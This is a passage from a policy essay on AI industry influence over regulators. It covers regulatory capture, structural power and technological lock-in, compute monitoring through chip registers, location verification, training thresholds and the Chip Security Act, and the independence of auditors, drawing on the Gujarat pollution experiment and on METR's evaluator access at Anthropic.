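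Intel needed the grants more than the government needed Intel to accept its terms, which looks like the opposite of structural power. But the stake could make the government more sympathetic to Intel later, because the Commerce Department now owns part of a company whose exports it regulates, and a fall in the share price would embarrass the officials who announced the deal as a success.

The department is extending the practice. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in return for minority stakes. The manufacturer GlobalFoundries would receive up to $300 million of this. The letters are not final agreements. Todd Young, a Republican senator who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, has said the law was never meant to let the government take a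 major stake in a company like Intel.

So far the government's financial interest in these companies is small. If a favourable policy raised Intel's market value by $20 billion, the government's 10% stake would gain $2 billion on paper, about 0.03% of a year's federal spending. The tariff on Nvidia's H200s can't have raised much either, because Nvidia shipped so few to China. Any bias is more likely to come from officials' pride in a deal than from the Treasury's need for the money.

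Herrera uses a broader idea of structural power, from the political economist Susan Strange, in which a company has power if it can shape the conditions under which others act, for example by controlling finance, supply chains or technical standards. Herrera considers this especially important for countries that may use AI widely without controlling the finance, infrastructure or technology behind it. The idea describes their position well, but it is harder to test than Lindblom's because almost every large supplier shapes the conditions for someone.

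### How technical systems gain momentum

The historian of technology Thomas Hughes developed the concept of momentum in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification. Companies, government agencies, universities and professional societies grow up around a large technical system, and he thought that these organizations and the machines tend to "maintain their steady growth and direction". People still make the choices. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that social pressures, as well as technical possibilities, influence the technology's course.

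Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe how American utilities gained momentum. When Samuel Insull took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892, the city had 20 competing suppliers. Insull adopted large steam turbines, which made each unit of power cheaper, and by 1907 had merged the suppliers into a virtual monopoly. Lower prices attracted more customers, whose demand justified even bigger turbines. Adjusted for inflation, the household price fell from 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970. Banks profited from lending to utilities, manufacturers from selling them equipment, and universities set up courses to train their engineers, so all of them had reasons to want this growth to continue.

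Capture contributed to this momentum. Insull argued for government regulation as early as 1898, because it would make borrowing cheaper and protect utilities from city takeovers. Hirsh and Sovacool think utilities later captured their regulators, who had few resources and enjoyed the prestige of a successful industry. By then utilities hardly needed to press for growth, since their customers, lenders and suppliers wanted it too.

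### How an early lead can decide the outcome

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how buyers can settle on the worse of two technologies even if each buyer chooses sensibly. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. The numbers below come from that article, but the chips are added as an illustration.

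Suppose companies choose, one after another, between two kinds of AI chip. Chip A works well from the start and improves slowly. Chip B starts badly, but as programmers write software for it and engineers fix its faults, it improves three times as fast as A. Once *n* companies have bought a chip, it is worth 10 + 0.1*n* to the next buyer if it is A and 4 + 0.3*n* if it is B.

| Number of earlier buyers | Value of A if they all bought A | Value of B if they all bought B |
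|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first company buys A, because 10 is more than 4. That purchase makes A slightly better and leaves B at 4, so every later company buys A too. The first 100 buyers get 1,495 in total from A, but they would have got 1,885 from B.

A government that knew this in advance could pay early buyers to choose B. It would have to cover a gap of 6 for the first buyer and less for each later one, until the gap closed after 20 buyers, at a total cost of 63. If it waited until 50 companies had bought A, it would have to subsidise 37 buyers, at a cost of about 207. A subsidy that is too small or ends too early has no lasting effect. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, makes the same point about governments that try to sustain a losing technology with modest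 support.

In another version of the model, neither chip is better overall. Half the buyers initially prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Once either chip is more than 20 buyers ahead, everyone prefers it, so which one takes the market depends on chance.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody usually owns the better technology and can pay to get it adopted. B's manufacturer, for instance, could sell at a loss to the first 20 buyers and recover the money later. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, replies that in the best-documented cases nobody knew early on which technology would turn out better. To take those early losses, B's manufacturer needs both confidence in its chip and enough money to wait. Google and Amazon have been able to spend years developing their own chips, so Nvidia's lead is less secure than A's in the example.

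Returns to adoption don't always increase, either. Arthur expected most ways of generating power to share the market, because each becomes more expensive as it uses up good sites or fuel. Parts of the AI build-out are already becoming more expensive as they grow. After years of falling, computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker. Shortages give buyers a reason to try alternatives, which works against lock-in.

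### Contracts, buildings and the hardware lottery

Long contracts add to momentum because a company has to pay whether or not it still wants what it ordered. Suppose an AI developer has promised to pay $10 billion a year for compute, and a new safety law would keep a quarter of that compute idle. The developer would lose $2.5 billion a year, while a rival that rents by the month could rent less. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion and Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion, which gives both companies a strong reason to keep the build-out going, even if they come to doubt that it is wise. Some contracts, such as Anthropic's in Memphis, are much easier to leave.

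Power contracts tend to last much longer than chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years so that Constellation could restart it. Large-load tariffs, which protect households and other customers from paying for abandoned sites, also commit data centres for years. A data centre that must pay for 85% of its reserved capacity for 12 years, as in Ohio, has little reason to use less than that, and its owner is less likely to abandon it.

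Choices about equipment can outlast the equipment. Puffert gives the example of railways, which still use a gauge from the early nineteenth century although none of the track from that time is still in use. Companies replaced rails and rolling stock a few at a time, and each new piece had to fit the old ones. Data-centre owners face a milder version of the same problem. If a company designs a building's cooling and power supply for one type of rack, new servers that fit that design will be cheaper to install.

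Researchers adapt to existing machines too. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training neural networks by the 1980s, but the methods needed huge numbers of simple calculations that ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics chips, designed for video games, did them well. Hooker notes that a 2012 experiment used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and that a year later a similar result needed two cores and four graphics chips.

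Today's AI chips are designed around those same calculations, so an unusual method may run slowly on them and look worse than it is. Liebowitz and Margolis's answer is weaker for research methods than for chips, because usually nobody owns a method and so nobody can profit from supporting it through its early failures. But some neglected methods probably lost because they were worse, and Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody knows how well these methods would perform on hardware that suited them.

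### What stopped earlier build-outs

The utilities lost momentum in the 1970s. Turbines had stopped getting more efficient, and the largest units were unreliable, so utilities could no longer offset rising costs. After the 1973 energy crisis, growth in electricity use fell from about 7% a year to an average of 2.4% over the next three decades. Then an obscure part of the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 encouraged small independent power plants. Hirsh and Sovacool credit it with starting to break the utilities' control over generation, an effect few people had intended.

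Nuclear power's expansion stopped more abruptly. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, when they expected demand to keep doubling every ten years. They finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, and they cancelled more than 100 orders in all. Orders had almost stopped by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame. Slower growth in demand, high interest rates and cost overruns had made the plants too expensive. Some utilities kept building anyway. The Washington Public Power Supply System started five reactors, finished one and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

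In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, calculated that it was doubling about once a year. Investors stopped lending when the expected revenue didn't arrive, and WorldCom, one of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. The unused cable later helped make internet access cheap.

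Demand for both nuclear power and telecoms grew more slowly than the builders had assumed, and they ran short of affordable finance. Public opposition mattered less. AI companies still have more customers than they can serve, so they don't yet face a shortfall in demand, but they are also building years ahead of it. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting argue in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that large technical systems go through further phases, including contestation, after they gain momentum. The local campaigns of 2026 look like an early case of contestation, while the system is still growing quickly.

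### Why lobbying rules cannot cure dependence

If Virginia banned corporate donations, published a record of every meeting with a lobbyist and barred former officials from working for data-centre companies, capture would become harder. But a legislator who feared losing investment to Ohio would still face the same pressure.

That fear would shrink if the states agreed not to offer exemptions, much as the EU limits state aid. A government that depends on one company's services can pay to keep a second supplier in business, or own some compute itself. Officials can counter momentum by making decisions open to review, such as approving a large site in stages or granting an exemption for five years at a time. All of these measures have drawbacks. Lenders charge more when a project's future is uncertain, and a utility that offers a data centre a shorter contract leaves households with more of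 the risk.

The distinction also affects whom to blame. An official who protects investment because the region needs jobs may be serving voters well or being too timid, but has not given in to improper pressure.

### Telling capture, structural power and momentum apart

Three questions, asked in order, help to separate the explanations for a decision that favours an industry:

1. Would officials have decided differently if the companies had not lobbied, donated or made threats? If so, and the decision departed from the public interest, it was capture.
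2. If not, would they have decided differently if they had been sure that the investment or service would stay? That points to structural power.
3. If not, would they have decided differently if nobody had yet built or signed anything? That points to momentum.

If the answer to all three is no, officials probably just agreed with the policy.

Lobbying, structural power and momentum each require different evidence. Drafts and meeting records can show the effect of lobbying. To detect structural power, researchers could compare states that companies lobby equally hard, some of which have many other sources of jobs and tax revenue. Momentum should lead states to treat old projects differently from new ones. If a state refuses exemptions to new data centres but keeps honouring those it has already granted, its existing commitments explain this better than fear of losing investment does.

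PJM's formula for sharing the cost of power lines seems to reflect momentum, because planners designed it before data centres were a large part of demand. Virginia's exemption probably involves momentum, competition between states and lobbying. Signed agreements protect existing operators, competition with other states protects the offer to new ones, and the industry lobbies to keep both.

Threats to leave are the hardest to classify. If legislators already feared that a company would leave, its threat made no difference, and structural power explains the result. If they feared this only because the company threatened it, the threat changed their decision. A company that never meant to leave and won a concession the public didn't need to make has captured that decision by bluffing.

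## Compute monitoring and its dependence on industry

Compute monitoring is any measure that lets an overseer know where AI chips are, who uses them and for how much computation. Without it, a government has to take companies' word. The evidence it provides could expose smuggling and show which developers are training the most powerful models, but most of that evidence would have to come from the companies being monitored, often through software they wrote.

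### Why chips are easier to watch than algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few firms. Much later work builds on this argument.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws as much power as a town. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the size probably used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Compute is also excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

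Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Many steps in the AI supply chain have three or fewer manufacturers, whereas each item under the main international controls on nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

*Computing Power* has nineteen authors, five of whom, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI. This illustrates how much of the relevant expertise is inside the industry. It doesn't discredit the argument, since acting on it would put their own employer under observation.

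### A register of AI chips

The simplest measure is a register of advanced chips. Chip makers, distributors and resellers would report each transfer to an overseer, much as people report the sale of a car. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving every chip a physical identifier, perhaps using tiny manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. They doubt that a factory could sell many chips without reporting them, because few factories can make advanced chips and an overseer could check what materials each factory buys.

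A register records only the last reported transfer of each chip. It can't show whether the chip has since left the building or what it is computing, and it wouldn't include the chips Huawei makes unless China took part. Belfield would therefore add random audits, which can require checking only a small share of the chips. If 500 of a data centre's 10,000 registered chips are missing, an inspector who checks 60 serial numbers at random has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone, since 0.95 to the power of 60 is roughly 0.05. This works only if the operator can't choose which racks the inspector sees.

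### Working out where a chip is

Location verification would keep such a register up to date. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't easily answer for it.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply together covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, though it could be in Malaysia, Thailand or much of Indonesia. The same reply to a server in Seoul wouldn't rule out mainland China, because Beijing and Shanghai are both within 1,500 km.

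Real signals are slower, travelling through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and network equipment adds more delay. But delay only makes a chip look further away than it is, so a smuggler can't use a slow connection to make a distant chip seem close. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill of that name, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles. To confirm by timing alone that a chip is within that distance, a landmark server would need a reply within roughly half a millisecond, so these servers would have to be quite near the data centres they check.

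The operator or the chip maker would normally collect these replies and report a problem to the government. A chip that fails to reply might be in China, but it might also be broken or unplugged. Some secure data centres have no outside connection, so their chips cannot reply. A chip in Malaysia passes the test even if a company in Beijing is renting it over the internet.

### Checks on cloud customers

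Cloud providers could help monitor remote users. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. A similar rule for cloud computing would require providers to verify who rents their chips and report unusually large use to a regulator. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

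These checks would miss any company that owns its chips. A provider may also know which company signed the contract without knowing who controls that company, and a customer that spreads its work over several providers may look small to each of them.

A customer's name also doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip receives only a long sequence of very basic instructions, and that looking more closely could expose private data and trade secrets. A provider can still learn something from the pattern of use, because chips that serve a chatbot constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips that train a model mostly read data stored nearby.

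### Counting the operations in a training run

Governments have also asked developers to report how much computation goes into their largest models. Computation is usually counted in operations, which are single additions or multiplications, and the best-known threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Biden's order required developers to notify the government of training runs above that size. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define the models it covers, and the EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>.

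Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Together they perform 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. The time they need to reach the threshold is

10<sup>26</sup> / (1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

or about 96 days. With twice as many chips, or chips twice as fast, it would take 48 days.

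An overseer could check a developer's figure against its cloud provider's invoices, because providers often charge by the chip-hour. The run in this example uses about 69 million chip-hours. If the developer paid for all of them but reports a run half that size, the overseer should ask how the rest were used. There may be a legitimate explanation, such as failed experiments or serving customers.

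Belfield describes a proposal for catching unreported runs. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

### What makes a threshold go out of date

Regulators use a compute threshold as a proxy for how dangerous a model will be, which they can't measure until training is over. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the amount they need halves every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, right at the threshold, would take an eighth of that in three years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow models, such as those for a particular area of science, could be dangerous even if trained with very little compute.

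Computation also gets cheaper, so the threshold covers more companies over time. At $2 per chip-hour, the 96-day run costs about $139 million. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the same run costs about $35 million four years later. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold aimed at the leading developers will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

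Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold to keep pace with the largest models. That would spare smaller firms, but it wouldn't help regulators track models that become easier to build. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations was enough to train a model with a dangerous ability, a government that raises the threshold to 10<sup>27</sup> will no longer be told about many of the models that have it. A regulator has to decide whether to monitor the leading developers or every developer that can reach a given level of capability, because a single threshold can't do both for long.

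Training thresholds also leave out inference, the computation a model does when people use it. Newer models improve their answers by working on a question for longer, so a model trained below the threshold may outperform one trained above it. Ball says several thresholds also failed to capture the first reasoning models, which developers improved through further training after the main run. SB 53 partly fixes this by counting the compute used for later training towards its total, but it doesn't count the compute used to answer questions.

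Distributed computing, in which a developer spreads one run over several sites, makes the run harder to spot. If five cloud providers each handle a fifth of the 96-day run, each sees about 14 million chip-hours, and nobody sees the total unless the providers report to the same place. Splitting the work slows it down because the sites have to keep exchanging results, but better methods and networks would reduce the delay. Belfield says major advances in distributed training or algorithms would leave much less reason to regulate through compute.

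### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills put forward for the annual defence bill, would make some of this monitoring compulsory. As Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed it to the House in June, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be any of the following:

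- periodic inspections at the data centre
- periodic statements by a trusted company that it still has all its chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- another method that the department considers reliable

The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could record each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in the sale to supply that information. But these rules would not cover chips inside the United States, where much of the world's AI training takes place. They would also not require information about how much computation a chip does.

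Nvidia has opposed such requirements with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. CAIS Action Fund replies that the act "explicitly forbids" all three, but this overstates the text. Huizenga's version specifies that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the chip. It leaves the department's other powers intact, so a future official who wanted kill switches couldn't rely on this act but might look for authority elsewhere.

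The reply is more convincing about the timing method. A chip can answer a landmark server without revealing what it is computing, and the owner can inspect the software that sends the answer. Nvidia's customers already let monitoring tools read each chip's temperature and power use, which reveal more about their work than a rough location does. Still, any program that has to run on every exported chip gives attackers another target, and the bill requires the department to study that risk before adding stronger mechanisms.

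CAIS Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion. That may have been true of an earlier draft, but it is inconsistent with a government record of every chip's location and user.

### Whether the technology works

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

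The two statements can both be true, because a method might be easy for Nvidia but hard for a smaller member of the association, or work in a laboratory but fail in thousands of data centres. The trade groups wanted someone to validate the method "at a global deployment scale" first. CAIS Action Fund calls this a trap, since nobody can show that a system works worldwide until somebody deploys it worldwide. The group also says that working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100.

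If Foster is right, legislators heard a more pessimistic view in public than Nvidia's engineers held. This resembles the models in which a utility hides its true costs from a regulator, except that here the hidden information was whether the rule was feasible. Foster found out by asking detailed technical questions that few other members of Congress could have asked.

The bill also became more lenient after its introduction. The original May version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted inspections and companies' own certifications, and the 2026 text extended the deadline to a year.

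Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure caused the delay, but offers no evidence and admits to having no legal experience. Allowing inspections makes sense because some data centres have no outside connection, whoever asked for the change. Rehman's stronger complaint is that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be random or unannounced, and an operator that knows the date can prepare.

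### What is running today

Nvidia has already built some monitoring. In December 2025 it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could choose to install. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, that the software monitors the "health, integrity, and inventory" of a customer's chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that it can also indicate which country a chip is in, without satellite positioning. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

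On 30 November 2026, at the height of the scandal over Jensen Huang, Nvidia made the location-tracking software compulsory for newer cloud providers outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses communication delays to check whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Eight months earlier, the trade association had questioned whether tracking was feasible.

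The number is small compared with the 140,000 advanced chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, according to an estimate cited in CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. The software also runs only in data centres that have agreed to install it, and a smuggler's customers have good reason to refuse. It could still help if Nvidia compares the chips the software reports with the chips it sold and asks about any that are missing.

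In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reports that a rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November and that Nvidia's software helps customers prepare for the department's audits. A Commerce Department auditor might therefore be reading records that Nvidia's software produced about its own customers.

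### Few companies to watch, few witnesses

A government can monitor AI chips because so few companies make and run them, but for the same reason it has hardly anyone else to ask. For each measure, the companies would hold most of the data and do much of the work:

| Measure | Who holds the data | Who writes the software | Who sets the threshold | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chip makers and resellers, plus the government if it keeps a copy | Could be the government | Commerce Department, by defining which chips count | Sellers and taxpayers |
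| Location verification | Chip makers and data-centre operators | Mostly chip makers | Commerce Department, by choosing what counts as proof | Chip makers, operators and their customers |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers | Cloud providers | Legislature or regulator | Cloud providers and their customers |
| Training reports | AI developers and cloud providers | AI developers | Legislature | AI developers |

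Public bodies fill the threshold column, but this is less reassuring than it looks because officials need technical advice to set a threshold, and the people best able to give it often work for the companies. Nvidia reportedly proposed a $1 billion threshold for some customer checks on H200 sales, and it had a large stake in that threshold.

Location verification is the most exposed of the four measures to industry influence. If the Commerce Department tracked a million chips abroad and 1% of them missed a reply each week for innocent reasons, it would get 10,000 false alarms a week. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the act would require ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Even if they did nothing else, each would have 1,000 false alarms a week to investigate. Someone has to decide how long a chip can go without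 replying before it triggers an investigation, and Nvidia would know far more than the department about how often its chips fail. If Nvidia recommended a long limit, officials would struggle to tell whether the hardware required it or the company was protecting its sales.

Nvidia loses business when it refuses a suspicious buyer. According to CAIS Action Fund, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, has said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". But Nvidia also has reasons to want smuggling caught, since another scandal could cost it far more than a few lost orders, and it would prefer tracking to a ban on exports to whole regions. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how closely anyone is watching.

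Nvidia's influence would often be hard to classify. If a department uses Nvidia's software because it has no alternative, its dependence gives the company a form of structural power. If Nvidia lobbied to keep the department from building an alternative, or pressed for a limit that it knew would hide diversion, that would be capture.

Usually the capture would be weak, because even an imperfect check catches more smugglers than no check. It could become strong if officials relied on the check to allow exports they would otherwise refuse. Huizenga's text invites the Commerce Department to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms, and supporters present larger exports as one of the bill's main benefits. The United States can safely sell more chips to its partners if the mechanism works, but if it fails, more chips could reach China than under a restriction with no monitoring.

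Governments can reduce this dependence by comparing records from companies with different interests. TSMC records how many chips it made, Nvidia how many it sold, a utility how much power a data centre used, and a cloud provider how many chip-hours it billed. A false report from one of them would conflict with the others' records unless they had all agreed on it. But the method works less well when one company fills several of these roles. An overseer would have far fewer independent records to compare for a training run that Google does on its own chips in its own data centres.

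The government has some leverage of its own. Belfield suggests allowing developers to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. That could be a powerful incentive, because the chips are scarce and every leading developer needs them. It would also let an official favor one developer over another by speeding up or delaying an approval.

### Could monitoring protect large companies?

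Companies may also gain from monitoring that is too strict, if their smaller rivals find it harder to bear. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act's reporting duties to cost companies that don't need an export licence less than $214 million a year in total, and thinks these companies would already have most of the information. But the estimate excludes the cost of new licence conditions, because a condition for getting a licence doesn't legally count as a mandate. The excluded costs could well include the largest expense, which is fitting and maintaining the security mechanisms.

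The choice of mechanism may matter more than the cost. Under Huizenga's text, an American cloud company that keeps secure control of its chips could satisfy the rule by certifying that they are all accounted for. A Malaysian or Indian competitor could certify only if the Commerce Department had judged it reliable, and would otherwise face inspections or location checks. The distinction has a good security reason, because American courts can punish an American company that lies, but it would also give Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local providers in dozens of countries.

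Nvidia's own requirement is similarly selective. It applies to newer cloud providers abroad, which fits the suspicions about Megaspeed, but not to Nvidia's largest customers. It may also give Nvidia detailed information about its smaller customers' equipment, which would be useful in future sales negotiations.

Other companies would profit from the monitoring. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill and acknowledged that they develop location-tracking technology and would benefit. NBC obtained the letter, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The companies' interest doesn't make the bill a bad one, and they could help correct the industry's influence, because a government that can buy tracking from them depends less on Nvidia. But they also have a reason to exaggerate how much smuggling their products would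 stop.

### How a government might misuse the data

A record of who owns the world's AI chips would be valuable to investors and the companies' competitors. Sastry and colleagues warn that it would attract espionage, and that even an employee who left the regulator for one of the companies could take useful secrets with them. The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest, because it now owns part of Intel and would hold details of the foreign customers of Intel's rivals.

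A government that can see which customers use a lot of compute could also use the system against people it dislikes, for example by putting pressure on the providers that serve a newspaper or an opposition party. The danger grows if monitoring turns into control. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that stop working without remote authorisation, and training runs that need permission from several parties. Either measure could stop a reckless developer, but it would also give enormous power to whoever controls the permissions. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and ordinary computing, limiting advance controls to risks that justify them, and periodically reviewing which chips the rules should cover.

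Foreign buyers already worry about this. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, alleging that Nvidia's chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to make the accusation whether or not it was true. A tracking law would make such claims easier to believe, and some buyers in other countries might choose chips that Washington can't track. CAIS Action Fund expects tracking to help foreign sales, because without it the United States may have to refuse sales to whole regions where smuggling is common.

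### Private overseers instead of compute rules

Ball considers compute-based governance inadequate while AI is changing quickly, though he doesn't dismiss it outright. Moving the threshold wouldn't fully answer his objection, which is that a rule for "the model" applies to something that keeps changing. A developer may alter a model's internal settings almost every week, and future models may learn continuously. He would regulate the company instead, including its research practices, its security and the models it uses only internally.

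Under his proposal, the government would license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost and method, and could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Because nobody's duties would depend on a count of operations, developers would have nothing to gain by lobbying over that number.

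They could still lobby over which bodies get a licence and how much protection from lawsuits a certificate brings. A rule for the leading companies also needs some way to identify them, and compute is one of the few measures that a company can't easily hide. SB 53 combines the two approaches by basing its heaviest duties on both a company's revenue and compute.

Private certification also can't replace a chip register. It would reveal a good deal about developers that choose to join, but chip smugglers and companies training models in secret would not apply. Competition between overseers could also lower standards, because developers may prefer the body that requires the least of them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would have to withstand pressure from some of the richest companies in the world.

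## Keeping overseers independent of the companies

A company has power over its overseer if it can choose, pay or dismiss the overseer, or censor its reports. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose, paid and could replace the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2009 four economists began an experiment to test what would happen if the factories lost those powers.

### The Gujarat experiment

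In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The court tried to prevent cheating. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

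It didn't succeed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

The economists and the state regulator studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

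- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

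Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a pollutant as within the legal limit in 29% of readings. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, which they could neither choose nor lose as clients. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

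About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group, and nearly all of the improvement was in their wastewater. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took severe action in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

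The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, but the accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

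An AI evaluator has a harder job than a pollution auditor. Two laboratories can test the same wastewater for the same chemical, but there is no standard test for whether a model would deceive its developer.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October 2026 the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees now have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

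Anthropic chose METR, but METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

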